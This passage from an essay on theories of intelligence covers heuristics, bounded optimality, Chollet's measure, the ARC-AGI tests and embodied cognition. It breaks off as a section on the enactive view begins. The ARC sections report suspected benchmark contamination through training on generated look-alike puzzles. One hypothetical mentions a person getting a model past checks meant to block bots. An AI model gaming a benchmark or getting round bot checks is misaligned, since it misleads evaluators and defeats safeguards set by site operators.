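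In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested whether ignoring evidence to save effort reduces accuracy. They used 20 real data sets on topics such as school dropout rates and house prices, fitting each method to half of the items and testing it on the other half. The methods included multiple regression, which calculates the weights that best fit the data, and tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them equal weight.

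| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data it had already seen and the least accurate on new data. With few examples, some patterns in the data are accidental, and a flexible method adjusts its weights to fit those too, which statisticians call *overfitting*. A rigid rule misses some real patterns but is less affected by accidental ones.

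The same thing happens in investing. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 models for choosing investments with the rule of dividing money equally. No model did consistently better than the equal split across seven data sets. They estimated that the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

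Gigerenzer calls a rule *ecologically rational* when it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out one such match exactly. Suppose that the correct weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so adding up all the weights always gives the same answer as stopping at the first cue that separates the options, and take the best loses no accuracy. If the correct weights are equal, take the best can be much less accurate than adding them up.

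The margins in the table are small, and ordinary regression is not the strongest possible competitor. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love, 2018) showed that rules such as tallying and take the best are limiting cases of statistical models that start with very strong assumptions and barely adjust them to the data. Models with more moderate assumptions did best in the paper's simulations. So the advantage on new data seems to come from not relying too heavily on a small sample, and ignoring most of the cues does this crudely. Ignoring cues still saves effort, but less than it appears to, because somebody first has to learn the validities, and the 83 cities in the original study make 3,403 pairs.

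### Paying for thought

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian brought limits on computation into the optimisation view itself. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, which no physical machine can do in a complicated world. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they proposed choosing the best program instead:

ℓ* = arg max V(ℓ, M, E, U), over every program ℓ that can run on machine M,

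where V is the expected utility, on the scale U, that the program achieves when it runs on M in environment E. A chess program that finds the perfect move after a century loses every game on time. A *bounded-optimal* program may play many imperfect moves, provided that no other program for the same machine gets better results within the clock.

Finding the best program is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, however complex the problems become. For example, suppose an agent doesn't know its deadline but uses a method whose running time must be set in advance. The agent can run the method for 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, and give the latest finished answer when interrupted. If it is interrupted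 just before 15 seconds have passed, it gives the answer from the 4-second run. The total time elapsed is always less than four times the length of the last finished run, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing the deadline.

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, assumes that the mind uses the procedure h that maximises

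E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the computation].

A simple case comes from *One and Done?* (Vul and colleagues, 2014). A person choosing between two options imagines how things might turn out, and picks the option that comes out ahead in most of the imagined cases. If option A is the right choice with probability p, each imagined case favours A with probability p. Suppose that every value of p is equally common and that a correct choice earns 1 point. Then the accuracy and the net earnings, after paying for each imagined case, are:

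| Imagined cases | Accuracy | Net earnings at 0.02 each | Net earnings at 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.647 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0.640 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.614 | 0.664 |

Imagining unlimited cases would raise accuracy only to 75%. When each imagined case uses more resources, the best policy is to imagine one and act on it, which would look hasty to anyone who assumed that thinking used no resources. Lieder and Griffiths explain some well-known biases in the same way. For instance, people's estimates tend to stay too close to their starting number because each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before.

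A researcher who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal, which is the weakness of this approach. It becomes testable when the costs are fixed independently. For example, an experimenter can change the time pressure or the payment and check whether people's thinking time changes by as much as the formula predicts.

### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A sorting program has limited memory, but it has enough for its job and a procedure that always works, so it isn't intelligent under this definition, however fast it runs. An intelligent system in Wang's sense must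 cope with new tasks that can arrive at any moment and with evidence that may contradict its existing beliefs. AIXI doesn't meet the definition because it never runs short of time or memory.

Wang's program, NARS, gives an idea of what such a system might look like. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If w⁺ of the w relevant cases so far support the belief, its *frequency* is w⁺/w and its *confidence* is normally w/(w + 1). After one white swan, "swans are white" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After 99 white swans and one black one, the frequency is 0.99 and the confidence rounds to 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. NARS also divides its processing time among tasks by priority and forgets what it seldom uses. It gives the best answer it has found so far, and may give a different answer to the same question later.

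Legg and Hutter object that a condition about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every possible system has limited resources, they argue, there is no need to mention the limit. If somebody did discover a way to compute without limits, it would be odd to deny that a machine using it was intelligent. Wang answers that the condition changes what researchers build, because cutting down a method designed for unlimited resources doesn't make it a good method for scarce ones. The results on simple rules lend this some support. But Wang's definition provides no way to score two systems that both satisfy it, while the Legg-Hutter formula does, at least in principle.

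### Constrained optimisation or an alternative to it

Simon illustrated satisficing with someone selling a house, who must accept or refuse each offer as it comes. Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere from £200,000 to £300,000, and that waiting for another costs £2,000. A seller who refuses £280,000 has a one-in-five chance that the next offer will be higher, and a higher offer would add £10,000 on average. The expected gain is therefore £2,000, which equals the cost of waiting. So a seller who maximises expected profit should accept the first offer above £280,000, just as a satisficer with that aspiration level would.

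This seems to make satisficing a kind of optimisation that includes search costs, but Gigerenzer rejects that reading because including them makes the problem harder. Calculating the best amount of thought could easily take more thought than it saves. The maximising seller has to know the distribution of offers and how much would be lost by waiting, and then do the calculation, whereas the satisficer starts with a guess and adjusts it.

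Bounded optimality avoids this regress because a designer, evolution or a long period of learning finds a good program, and the agent only runs it. The agent is then an optimised system but may not itself be an optimiser. So a supporter of the definition claim can accept everything in this section up to Wang by adding the word "efficiently", as Yudkowsky did. The explanation claim is harder to defend, because Gigerenzer and Simon accept scoring decisions by accuracy or survival but deny that people reach those decisions by maximising anything. Predicting what a person will do next requires knowing the rule they use to decide.

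Wang departs further from the optimisation view and offers a real alternative to the definition claim. NARS has many tasks, some given to it and some it derived itself, and no overall score that they all contribute to. Whether an answer is reasonable depends on the system's experience so far, and a reasonable answer may turn out badly by any outside measure.

### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, was concerned with a different kind of scarcity, that of experience. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough hand-written knowledge or training data. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat the world champions in 2019. It could play only a small share of the game's characters,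 and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It was still skilled, winning over 99% of its public games, but it had needed an extraordinary amount of experience to acquire that skill.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *learning efficiency*, or in his phrase "skill-acquisition efficiency": how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. For a single task and course of training, the core of his formula is

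generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

All three terms are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction that the best solution to the training examples doesn't supply. *Priors* are the fraction that the system contains before training. *Experience* is the new, relevant information that the system receives during training. Chollet then averages over tasks and courses of training, giving more weight to more valuable tasks.

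Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and the best solution to the training examples supplies 40 of them, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. System A starts with 10 relevant bits, receives another 20, and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. System B starts with 40, receives another 60, and scores 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6), or 0.6. Both reach the same skill, but A is more than three times as intelligent by this measure.

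This approach still needs objectives, because each task needs a standard of success. Chollet's formula in effect divides achievement by the information used to reach it. It doesn't count computation, so a system that takes a month to learn from three examples scores the same as one that takes a second.

### The first two ARC tests

Nobody can calculate the formula, since it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet instead built a test meant to control the formula's terms, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only *core knowledge*, the basic grasp of objects, geometry and so on that psychologists find in infants. Relying only on this knowledge is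 meant to equalise priors, and the handful of examples limits experience. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

Scores on the test stayed low for several years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Language models did worse, with GPT-4o scoring only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

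ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original test. The winners of that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the original.

Some of this progress may be the bought skill that Chollet warned about. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered a subject, and that this had led to new kinds of contamination. A developer can prepare a model for the secret puzzles without seeing them, by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning until millions of examples cover almost everything the test might contain. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a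 run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

Other entrants did less well with far fewer resources. *ARC Prize 2025* reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Nicky Case and Nora Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short programs that fit the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. GPT-6.2 is clearly the better solver, but which of them is more economical depends on whether one counts money, computation, training data or the knowledge that their makers built in by hand. The accounts in this section differ on which of these to count.

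### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, released in March 2026, measures economy directly. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. The player is not told the rules or the aim, and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and win. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, and kept only games that at least two members of the public had finished at the first attempt.

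If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error scores almost nothing. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result, and later levels count for more. In a game of five levels the weights are 1 to 5, so an AI that equals the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15, or about 47%.

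The meaning of "human level" here depends on which people AI is compared with. The ARC Prize Foundation first used the second-best human on each level, and later switched to the median of those who finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%.

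When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every frontier model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September. Both results come from the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. Astra reached 99.9% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In a run with that setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level.

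Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November the Foundation's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Many smaller models remained near the bottom. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can solve static puzzles evidently won't always be good at learning through action.

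The Foundation had expected humans to remain more action-efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but its analysts found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said the key unanswered question was how robust the ability is.

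### What a perfect score establishes

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% led to a dispute about what the test had measured. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In OpenAI's setup, Astra also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the same two changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

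The formula for bounded optimality scores a program together with the machine it runs on, and memory is part of that machine. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and it would be strange to treat the result as a measure of their true intelligence. Chollet takes a similar position. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rules out software that someone built for the test or that contains knowledge of its format. By that standard, Astra's higher score is legitimate.

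The score does not count the cost of thinking, since only moves in the game count as actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, and estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Thermodynamic measures of intelligence take this kind of comparison further ("Theories now under construction"). Lieder and Griffiths would subtract such costs, so a model can pass the test for learning from little experience and still be wasteful by the standard of resource rationality.

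Chollet's definition counts both priors and experience against a system, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience a model gains inside the game. How much a model brings from training is unknown and probably enormous. It may include practice at this kind of puzzle, since companies have known the format for months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor on these games too, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, yet did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this was consistent with the model having trained on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game could be chance and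 that only detailed scores from many more unfamiliar games would settle the question.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that, after the September result, Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It still declined to call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

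The Foundation announced its position in advance, and 135 small games are a narrow sample of "any skill", though critics may suspect that the standard changes whenever a model meets it. Astra has shown that a machine can work out unfamiliar rules from fewer attempts than most people need. Before 2026, the failure of such systems to do this was the strongest reason for thinking that they merely retrieved what they had memorised.

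It is harder to say whether Astra satisfies Chollet's definition, because the answer depends on how to count the prior knowledge and experience of the model and the human players. The model was trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The human players had the results of evolution and a childhood, in which people learn language from far less data than a model needs ("The developmental view: intelligence as something that grows"). Chollet's formula requires all of this to be measured in bits relevant to the task, and nobody knows how to do that for a person or a large model.

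## The embodied view: intelligence shared between brain, body and surroundings

A system that is short of time and memory can save computation by leaving some of the work to its body and surroundings. Supporters of the *embodied view* think animals do this constantly, and that AI researchers credit the brain with work it doesn't do. Some also argue that a system without a body can't be intelligent.

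### Brooks's robots

A typical mobile robot of the early 1980s used its sensors to build a model of the room, used the model to work out a plan, and then carried out the plan. An error in the model spoiled everything that followed, and so did a person who crossed the room while the robot was still planning. Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described a different design. Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided the control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete activity. All the layers run at the same time. An early robot had three:

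1. The lowest layer avoids collisions. It treats each sonar reading as a push away from an object, so the robot stops before it hits a wall and backs away from anyone who approaches.
2. The second layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random direction and combines this with the pushes from nearby objects.
3. The third layer explores. It picks out a distant open place, replaces the random direction with a course towards it, and corrects the course whenever an obstacle has turned the robot aside.

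A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer can work without the higher one, so if the third layer fails, the robot still wanders safely. If someone steps into the robot's path while it is exploring, the lowest layer turns it away and the third layer then brings it back on course. An observer sees a sensible detour, although no part of the robot contained a plan for one.

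Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. One behaviour drove it towards anything shaped like a table, and another turned it to face anything shaped like a can. The arm reached out when it detected that the wheels had stopped, so the wheels didn't need to send it a message. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Brooks's slogan for this approach was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again has less need to remember what it saw.

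Brooks allowed some internal models, although critics often took him to reject them all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes a later clarification in which he rejects AI's traditional representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but allows "representations which are partial models of the world". His rejection of explicit goals challenges the explanation claim. "It is trying to collect cans" is a good summary of what Herbert did, but nothing in Herbert represented that objective. To find out why it had missed a can, an engineer would have had to look at the separate behaviours.

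Herbert missed many cans, and there is no record that it ever completed a collecting trip without a fault. No later robot built purely in layers did better. The higher layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force the designers to rework everything above it. Roboticists later kept the fast reactive layers but added a planner on top.

### Walking without a controller

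*Passive-dynamic walkers* are machines that can walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Their legs swing like pendulums, their knees lock and unlock by themselves, and gravity replaces the energy lost at each footfall. Their gait looks strikingly human. Such a walker does no computation, but it is an optimised system in the terms used earlier, because its designers searched for leg lengths and weights that would make it walk.

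Passive walkers can't cross level ground, so Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) built three robots on the same principle but powered them with small motors instead of a slope. The Cornell University robot's sensors detect only contact with the ground, and its control system only has a motor extend one ankle when the other foot lands.

Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their *cost of transport*, the energy used divided by weight times distance. The Cornell robot weighs about 127 newtons (13 kg), walks at 0.4 metres a second and uses 11 watts, so its cost of transport is 11/(127 × 0.4), or about 0.2. A walking human's is also about 0.2. For Honda's Asimo, a humanoid that controlled the angle of every joint at all times, Collins and colleagues estimated 3.2, which is 16 times as much. Counting only the mechanical work done at the joints, the Cornell robot scores about 0.055 and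 Asimo 1.6. That is a larger gap, about 29 times, so inefficient motors don't explain the difference.

A suitable body also makes learning easier. The MIT robot in the same study learned to walk on flat ground by making small random changes to 35 numbers in its controller and keeping track of which ones helped. It needed about ten minutes, or 600 steps, and no practice in simulation. Earlier robots had needed ready-made movements or far more trials to learn to walk, because their bodies didn't already tend to walk.

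A body that saves energy by being suited to one gait is less suited to anything else. Bhounsule (2017) reviewed the field in *Control based on passive dynamic walking* and concluded that these robots were efficient but had shown limited stability, robustness and versatility. Humanoids designed for a wider range of movement have become more efficient. Reher (2016) reported that one called DURUS walked 3.9 km in a day with a cost of transport of 1.61, then the lowest figure for a humanoid but still eight times the human one.

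A person's movements can simplify a problem in a similar way. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it always appears to rise at a steady rate. The fielder then reaches the right place without estimating the ball's speed and angle or calculating where it will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* argues that this link between seeing and running replaces an internal simulation of the physics. The fielder's rule is also a good example of what Gigerenzer calls ecological rationality, because it is excellent for this task, though useless for most others.

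### The A-not-B error

A sceptic may say that physical skills such as walking and catching have little to do with thought, so psychologists who favour the embodied view have tried to explain an error that looks like a failure of understanding. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Infants between about 8 and 12 months old often reach towards A again. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who discovered the error, thought that infants of this age don't yet understand that an object exists independently of their own actions.

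In *The dynamics of embodiment*, Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001) argued that the error comes from how infants plan and remember reaches. In one version of the task, two identical objects stay in full view and the experimenter waves one of them. After six trials at A, the experimenter waves B, and after a three-second delay about 80% of infants aged 8 to 10 months still reach for A. Nothing is hidden, so the error can't come from a belief that the object has ceased to exist.

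Their model gives every direction in which the infant might reach a level of activation, which changes as follows:

1. Seeing the two objects raises the activation for both directions.
2. When the experimenter waves one object, its direction gets an extra burst.
3. The burst fades during the delay.
4. The experimenter pushes the objects within reach, which raises activation everywhere. The highest peak passes a threshold and suppresses its rivals, and the infant reaches in that direction.
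5. The reach leaves a trace that favours the same direction next time.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that six reaches have left a trace of 3 units at A, and that waving B adds 10 units at B, which halve every second. An infant allowed to reach at once goes to B, because 10 is more than 3. After three seconds, only 1.25 units remain at B, so the infant goes to A.

In the full equations, a strong enough burst partly sustains itself because neighbouring directions excite one another. Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009) used this in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* to predict that, without a delay, errors would become steadily rarer as the experimenter made the cue more striking. With a three-second delay, errors would remain common over a wide range of cues and then drop suddenly for the most striking ones. In the experiments, infants made fewer errors without a delay,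 and they needed a more striking cue to avoid errors after the longer wait.

The model's weak point is the role it gives to reaching. The psychologist Adele Diamond, in *Looking closely at infants*, replied that infants make the error just as often after only watching the experimenter take the toy from A. One reach to A also produces as many errors as three. Thelen's group could let watching leave a trace too, but then the error would no longer depend on the infant's own movements. Many psychologists now use the task to measure working memory and the ability to hold back a practised response, according to *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*. Both fit the model, which includes a fading memory and competition between responses. The model is therefore a good argument against explaining every mistake by a missing concept, but a weaker one for doing without internal representations,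 since its activation levels represent directions.

### Bodies that help their owners learn

Simulations let researchers vary the body while keeping the learning method the same. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) started with 576 random bodies, each made of a head and jointed limbs. Each body had a neural network that learned to move it by reinforcement learning over 5 million steps. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random, took the one that had earned the most reward at the end of its training, and added a slightly altered copy of it to the population. The copy did not inherit anything the original had learned.

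Within ten generations, the average time the best bodies took to reach a fixed level of skill had halved, although selection had rewarded only how well they moved at the end of training. This is probably because later bodies were more stable and used less energy, so their networks had less to control. However, the experiment didn't vary stability by itself, so the evidence is only a correlation. The surroundings in which bodies evolved also affected how well they learned. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over hills and rubble were better at learning most of a set of new tasks than bodies that had evolved on flat ground, even though both used the same learning method and inherited no training.

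In Chollet's terms, the shape of a learner's legs may count as prior knowledge. His formula gives a system a lower score for having more prior knowledge, so the faster learner would not necessarily be the more intelligent one. It is unclear how to measure, in bits, the knowledge contained in a leg's shape.

None of this conflicts with the optimisation view. Gupta and colleagues used one optimiser to produce bodies and another to train them, and Legg and Hutter's framework allows a body to be part of either the agent or the environment. But the results do show that attributing an ability to the controller alone can be misleading.

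### Grounding without a body

A stronger argument for the embodied view is that understanding symbols may require a body. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would go from one unknown symbol to another without learning what any of them referred to. *Grounding* is the connection to something outside the symbol system that gives a symbol its meaning. If only a body can supply that connection, a program without a body doesn't understand the text it handles.

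Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept the need for grounding but deny that it takes a body. They examine five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and argue that a system with the following four properties would satisfy them all:

- *Motivation.* The system must treat some states as better than others. Symbols alone don't have a ranking, so this requires grounding.
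- *Prediction.* This needs no grounding, since language models predict text from its statistics.
- *An understanding of causes.* The system must act and observe the results, in surroundings with consistent rules. A digital environment can provide these.
- *Learning from experience.* The system needs feedback from outside about which states are good, and a method of reaching better ones. Reinforcement learning already does this in games.

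Their example is a language model that runs on the internet, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain amount of money. It could sell software repairs and do more of whatever paid best.

The argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is stronger than the argument that it needs grounding. If all four properties are together enough for intelligence, and a bodiless system could have them, then a body isn't necessary. But showing that these properties are enough doesn't show that grounding is necessary, because something else might also be enough. The example also includes a person who transfers money and gets the model past checks meant to block bots. This person contributes no ideas, but acts as the model's body for a few important tasks.

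Ma and Narayanan also define grounding broadly enough that any environment with consistent rules and feedback can provide it. The claim that intelligence requires grounding is then close to the claim that an agent needs an environment, which Legg and Hutter's definition already assumes. Ma and Narayanan keep Brooks's main demand, that a system constantly interact with its surroundings, but do not require the system to have a physical body.

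Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal that a digital task could replace as a source of motivation. Enactive theorists would disagree, because they think that only a system that maintains itself has anything at stake ("The enactive view: intelligence rooted in living things that maintain themselves"). Ma and Narayanan concede more on physical intuition, such as the feel for how objects move and balance. They say that a system could in theory learn it from images and sound, but that experience through a body may be the only practical way.

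### A theorem about internal models

Whether intelligence needs a body is a separate question from whether it needs an *internal model*, an internal structure that a system uses to predict its environment. Brooks claimed that intelligence doesn't need such a model, and a theorem proved in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) bears directly on that claim.

The theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals made of several steps, such as "go to the store room, then fetch the key, then open the gate", or a choice between such sequences. Let n be the largest number of steps in its goals, and let δ measure how far it falls short of perfection. If δ is 0.1, then on every goal the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who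 only observes which actions the agent chooses for various goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer gives the agent choices that reveal what it expects to happen. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this number. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can step left first and then have at most k of its next ten pulls open the door, or step right first and then have more than k open it. When k is 6, a perfect agent steps right, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%. When k is 7, it steps left, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. The observer can infer from this switch that the lever works about seven times in ten. Repeating the test for every action and state lets the observer reconstruct the rules of the environment.

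For an event with a probability of one half, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps gives an estimate within 0.075 of the true value. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, but on goals of 1,001 steps, gives an estimate within 0.032. Even a mediocre agent therefore needs an accurate model if its goals are long. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent need not know about rare events.

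The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions for agents with δ below one half. But the goals must still refer to the true state of the world, so the agent may reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent need not know the underlying world.

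Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with goals only one step ahead need no model. No procedure can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices, however good the agent is. These results don't count against Brooks's robots, the walkers or the fielder. Herbert, for example, had one job and could not be given another. The theorem does rule out combining enough behaviours of this kind into an agent that handles any long task without learning how its world works.

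The theorem establishes less than "internal model" usually implies. It shows that the information must be present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores it in one place or uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The goals that reveal the model also closely resemble questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent that achieves them has the answers. An experiment in a small artificial world with 20 states gives a stronger reason to take the result seriously. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but its choices still revealed a fairly accurate model on average.

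The partial models that Brooks allowed may be enough in practice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a useful model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. If so, the remaining disagreement is about how much of the world a general agent must model internally and how much it can simply observe again when needed.

### What systems without bodies can and cannot do

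Language models are the best available test of how far intelligence can develop without a body. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, along with language, as ingredients of humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. It attributes chatbots' limitations to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

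The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against this, at least for one kind of achievement. The proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down came from language models with no physical experience of fluids. A defender of the embodied view can answer that the models learned from people who had that experience, and that mathematicians' ideas of flow, force and distance began with it. That may be true, but it changes the claim from one that each thinker needs a body to one that bodies were needed somewhere in the history of the ideas. Mathematics also suits intelligence without a body unusually well, because a program can check a proof without any contact with the physical world.

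Other evidence shows more specific gaps. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They were less close on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something by smell, and least close on features of movement, such as how much an action involves the legs. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features. This suggests that models can learn much of what people know from text, but less of what people know through their senses and muscles. The models date from around the time of GPT-4, so the size of the gaps may have changed. A model could also have learned what a smell is like for people without rating it as they do.

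*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. The questions came from ones that some model had already got wrong, so they probably exaggerate whatever models are worst at. Poor visual perception is also different from lacking a body, and better training on images might fix it without giving the model one.

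Robots provide a more direct test, because they have to act on what they perceive. Brooks's ideas have had some success here. Richens and colleagues cite several recent systems, some of them robots, that work across many tasks without a separately built model of the world, though they add that such systems may learn one implicitly. Progress has still been slower than in mathematics. Ma and Narayanan say AI is still subject to *Moravec's paradox*: chess and mathematics are fairly easy for computers, but things that people do without thinking, such as picking up an object, require enormous computation. They expected artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich enough digital world would be so hard to build, but by late 2026 the systems with the most impressive intellectual achievements had no bodies.

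## The enactive view: intelligence rooted in living things that maintain themselves

Brooks's robot Herbert had a body, but it had nothing at stake in finding a can. *Enactive* theorists think having something at stake matters more than having a body. They hold that goals and meaning exist only for a system that has to keep itself going, because only such a system can do well or badly by its own standard instead of a designer's. Living things are the clearest examples of such systems and, for some of these theorists, the only possible ones.

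### Autopoiesis

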